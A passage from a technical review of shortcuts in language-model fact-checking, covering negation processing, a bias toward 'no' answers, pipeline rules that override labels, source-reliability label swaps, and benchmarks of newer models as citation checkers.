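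| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

Chance is 50%, because there are only two candidate words. Adding the negation still moved the scores towards the right word in at least 95% of the pairs, though often not far enough to change the answer. Switching off attention in the late layers raised accuracy by 8 to 21 points, so those layers must have been weakening the effect of the negation. The researchers chose the best starting layer for each model using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gains are probably slightly larger than they would be on new sentences.

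They then traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process negation. In Llama, early layers attach "not" to the phrase it negates. Attention around layer 14 then promotes alternatives, such as "solid" for "not gas", and to a lesser extent suppresses the negated idea. Attention around layer 17 instead promotes words that would fit if the sentence had no negation.

This is strong evidence that both processes exist in these models, but the models were completing sentences without a passage of evidence to read. A verifier has to choose a label after reading a claim and a passage, which may involve other parts of the model. If late attention had the same effect there, a model would tend to treat "Aristotle did not visit Athens" as "Aristotle did visit Athens". Given evidence that he studied in Athens, it would answer Supported, whereas a model that had learned FEVER's phrases would correctly answer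 Refuted.

### A preference for answering "no"

Negation can also affect a verdict through the answer itself. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models prefer to answer "no" regardless of the question. They asked each question in two formats, one that required "yes" or "no" and one that offered two written-out answers to choose from. For each format they calculated

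Δ = accuracy when the right answer is no − accuracy when it is yes

and then

negative bias = ½ (Δ for yes-or-no − Δ for written-out answers)

If a model gets 80% of the "no" questions and 60% of the "yes" questions right in the first format, and 72% and 70% in the second, its bias is ½ (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.09. A model that tended to judge the facts themselves false should lean the same way in both formats, so the subtraction isolates the bias toward the word.

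Song and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o on seven datasets. They first checked whether each model had correct, incorrect or no relevant knowledge for each question. The bias was strongest when the model had no relevant knowledge, and in that case it was positive in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Adding a relevant text to the prompt reduced the bias, while asking the model to reason step by step usually increased it.

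Offering "I don't know" as an answer also helped, because it replaced a larger share of "no" answers than "yes" answers. When the correct answer was "yes" but GPT-4o lacked the knowledge to answer, 62% of its "no" answers changed to "I don't know", compared with 34% of its "yes" answers. But Qwen also changed 60% of its correct "no" answers to "I don't know" on questions for which it had the right knowledge.

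These tests used questions rather than claims with evidence, so the results apply most directly to claim-only tests that ask for "true" or "false". The bias could partly explain why Qwen3-14B accepted far fewer true AVeriTeC claims after Lu and Setiawan masked the names in them, since we would expect this from a model that answers "false" when it cannot recall anything. A verifier that has evidence and can answer NEI should be less affected. The bias also depends on the format, so it may be weaker when the label is "Refuted" instead of "no".

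### Search errors, judgement errors and rules

When a complete fact-checking system gives the wrong label, the error may not come from the verifier. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims from search to final answer in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, using Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. In one set of tests, the system searched small collections made from the annotators' evidence, and a single search returned all the annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

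The system answered NEI for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled Supported or Refuted, although it had all the evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model itself chose NEI. In the other 18, a rule in the program replaced the model's label with NEI. One rule triggered an extra check when a claim contained a word such as "said" or "states", so it was also triggered by "35% of revenue goes to states", where "states" is a noun. On AVeriTeC, the rules together lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%.

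Some of the model's NEI answers are defensible. It did not treat evidence that a film is science fiction as proof that the film is not horror, which is close to FEVER's reasoning about Shakira's citizenship.

In five of the 18 cases, the model's written reasoning correctly found the claim false, but the model labelled it Supported. One was FEVER's claim that Labor Day "is incapable of" honouring workers' contributions. The FEVER shortcut would have favoured Refuted, since "incapable of" is one of the phrases most closely tied to that label. We would expect a similar error from a model that ignores negation, but only two of the five claims contained a negation. The label may also have referred to the model's own conclusion rather than the claim. In a separate test by Pavlíček and colleagues, similar contradictions occurred in eight of ten models with between 9 and 122 billion parameters.

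They then let the Qwen model's system search all of Wikipedia, or the full collection of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim.

| Evidence available | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small collections | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| Full collections | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |

On the two Wikipedia datasets, the system labelled 101 of the 128 Supported and Refuted claims correctly, whether it searched the small collections or the full Wikipedia. On the 65 NEI claims, its correct answers fell from 49 with the small collections to 14 with the full Wikipedia. The small collections contained nothing on the subject of 39 NEI claims, which made those claims easy, and the system got 38 of them right. Pairing FEVER's NEI claims with random sentences has the same weakness. The full Wikipedia contains related pages, and when the system searched it, it usually answered Supported or Refuted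 instead of NEI. It may have drawn on memory or on a loose match, or it may have found real evidence that the annotators missed. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check which.

### Trusting a source's label or name

Some fact-checking systems tell the model how reliable each source is. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) swapped the "high" and "low" reliability labels while keeping every source's name and text the same. They argue that the labels should affect a model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence, but not its verdict.

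Su and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and Veri-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to verify claims. Among confident answers, the swap changed 4% to 23% of the Qwen models' verdicts and 16% to 50% of Veri-R1's, depending on the dataset and prompt. They also trained the Qwen models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In the main test on AVeriTeC, this raised the larger Qwen model's share of changed verdicts from 10.5% to 15.0%.

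Many of these changes are defensible, because NEI is a reasonable answer when every source is unreliable. The increase after training came entirely from switches to or from NEI, which rose from 6.3% to 12.5%. Switches between Supported and Refuted, which are much harder to justify, fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. In the training data, every claim with a low-reliability source was Refuted. A model that had learned this pattern should have switched to Refuted more often, so the pattern probably doesn't explain the increase.

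Some of the changes may be random. Su and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable word every time and attribute every changed answer to the labels. But Pavlíček and colleagues used a similar setting, sent their model 293 identical requests twice, and got a different verdict for 20 of them. Repeating the original requests would show how many verdicts change without any swap. Random variation cannot explain all the changes, because random changes should go in both directions about equally often. For the smaller Qwen model after training, 73% of the changes involving NEI were switches to NEI, mostly where the swap had made reliable sources look unreliable.

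Because the names stayed the same, this experiment does not show that models trust sources by name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tests this more directly by having language models choose between news articles with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Showing the names substantially changed the choices, but the models still selected right-leaning stories that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Larger versions of Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral had stronger preferences than smaller ones, and telling the models to avoid bias had little effect. An agent that picks its own evidence could therefore favour certain outlets before it begins to verify a claim. A separate test is needed to show whether an outlet's name also changes the verdict on the same evidence.

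### Newer models as citation checkers

Several studies have tested more recent models on the related task of checking whether a source supports the statement that cites it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports how many of the hard cases each model caught and how often it raised a false alarm.

| Model | Hard cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 82.0% | 14.4% |
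| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 11.9% |

Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5.4 catch more cases without raising more false alarms. Claude caught the fewest cases and raised the fewest false alarms, so it may simply have had a higher threshold for flagging a case.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models on recognising statements supported by their sources. The models' F1 scores were between 0.65 and 0.75. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but the differences were within the margin of error. Only 18.4% of the statements were supported, so always answering "supported" would have given an F1 of 0.31.

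These models clearly used the sources but still made many mistakes. The scores do not show whether shared words, familiar names or negation caused the mistakes, because neither comparison changed one of these factors while keeping the rest of the example the same.

*SciTrue* (2026) covers even newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on scientific claims about tables and figures. Most of the remaining errors involved figures, so they are weak evidence about shortcuts in text. But the dataset had a shortcut, because the order of the claims' ID numbers helped predict the labels. The researchers submitted a version of their system that used this order, but kept it separate from their main results because using the order required no skill at verification.
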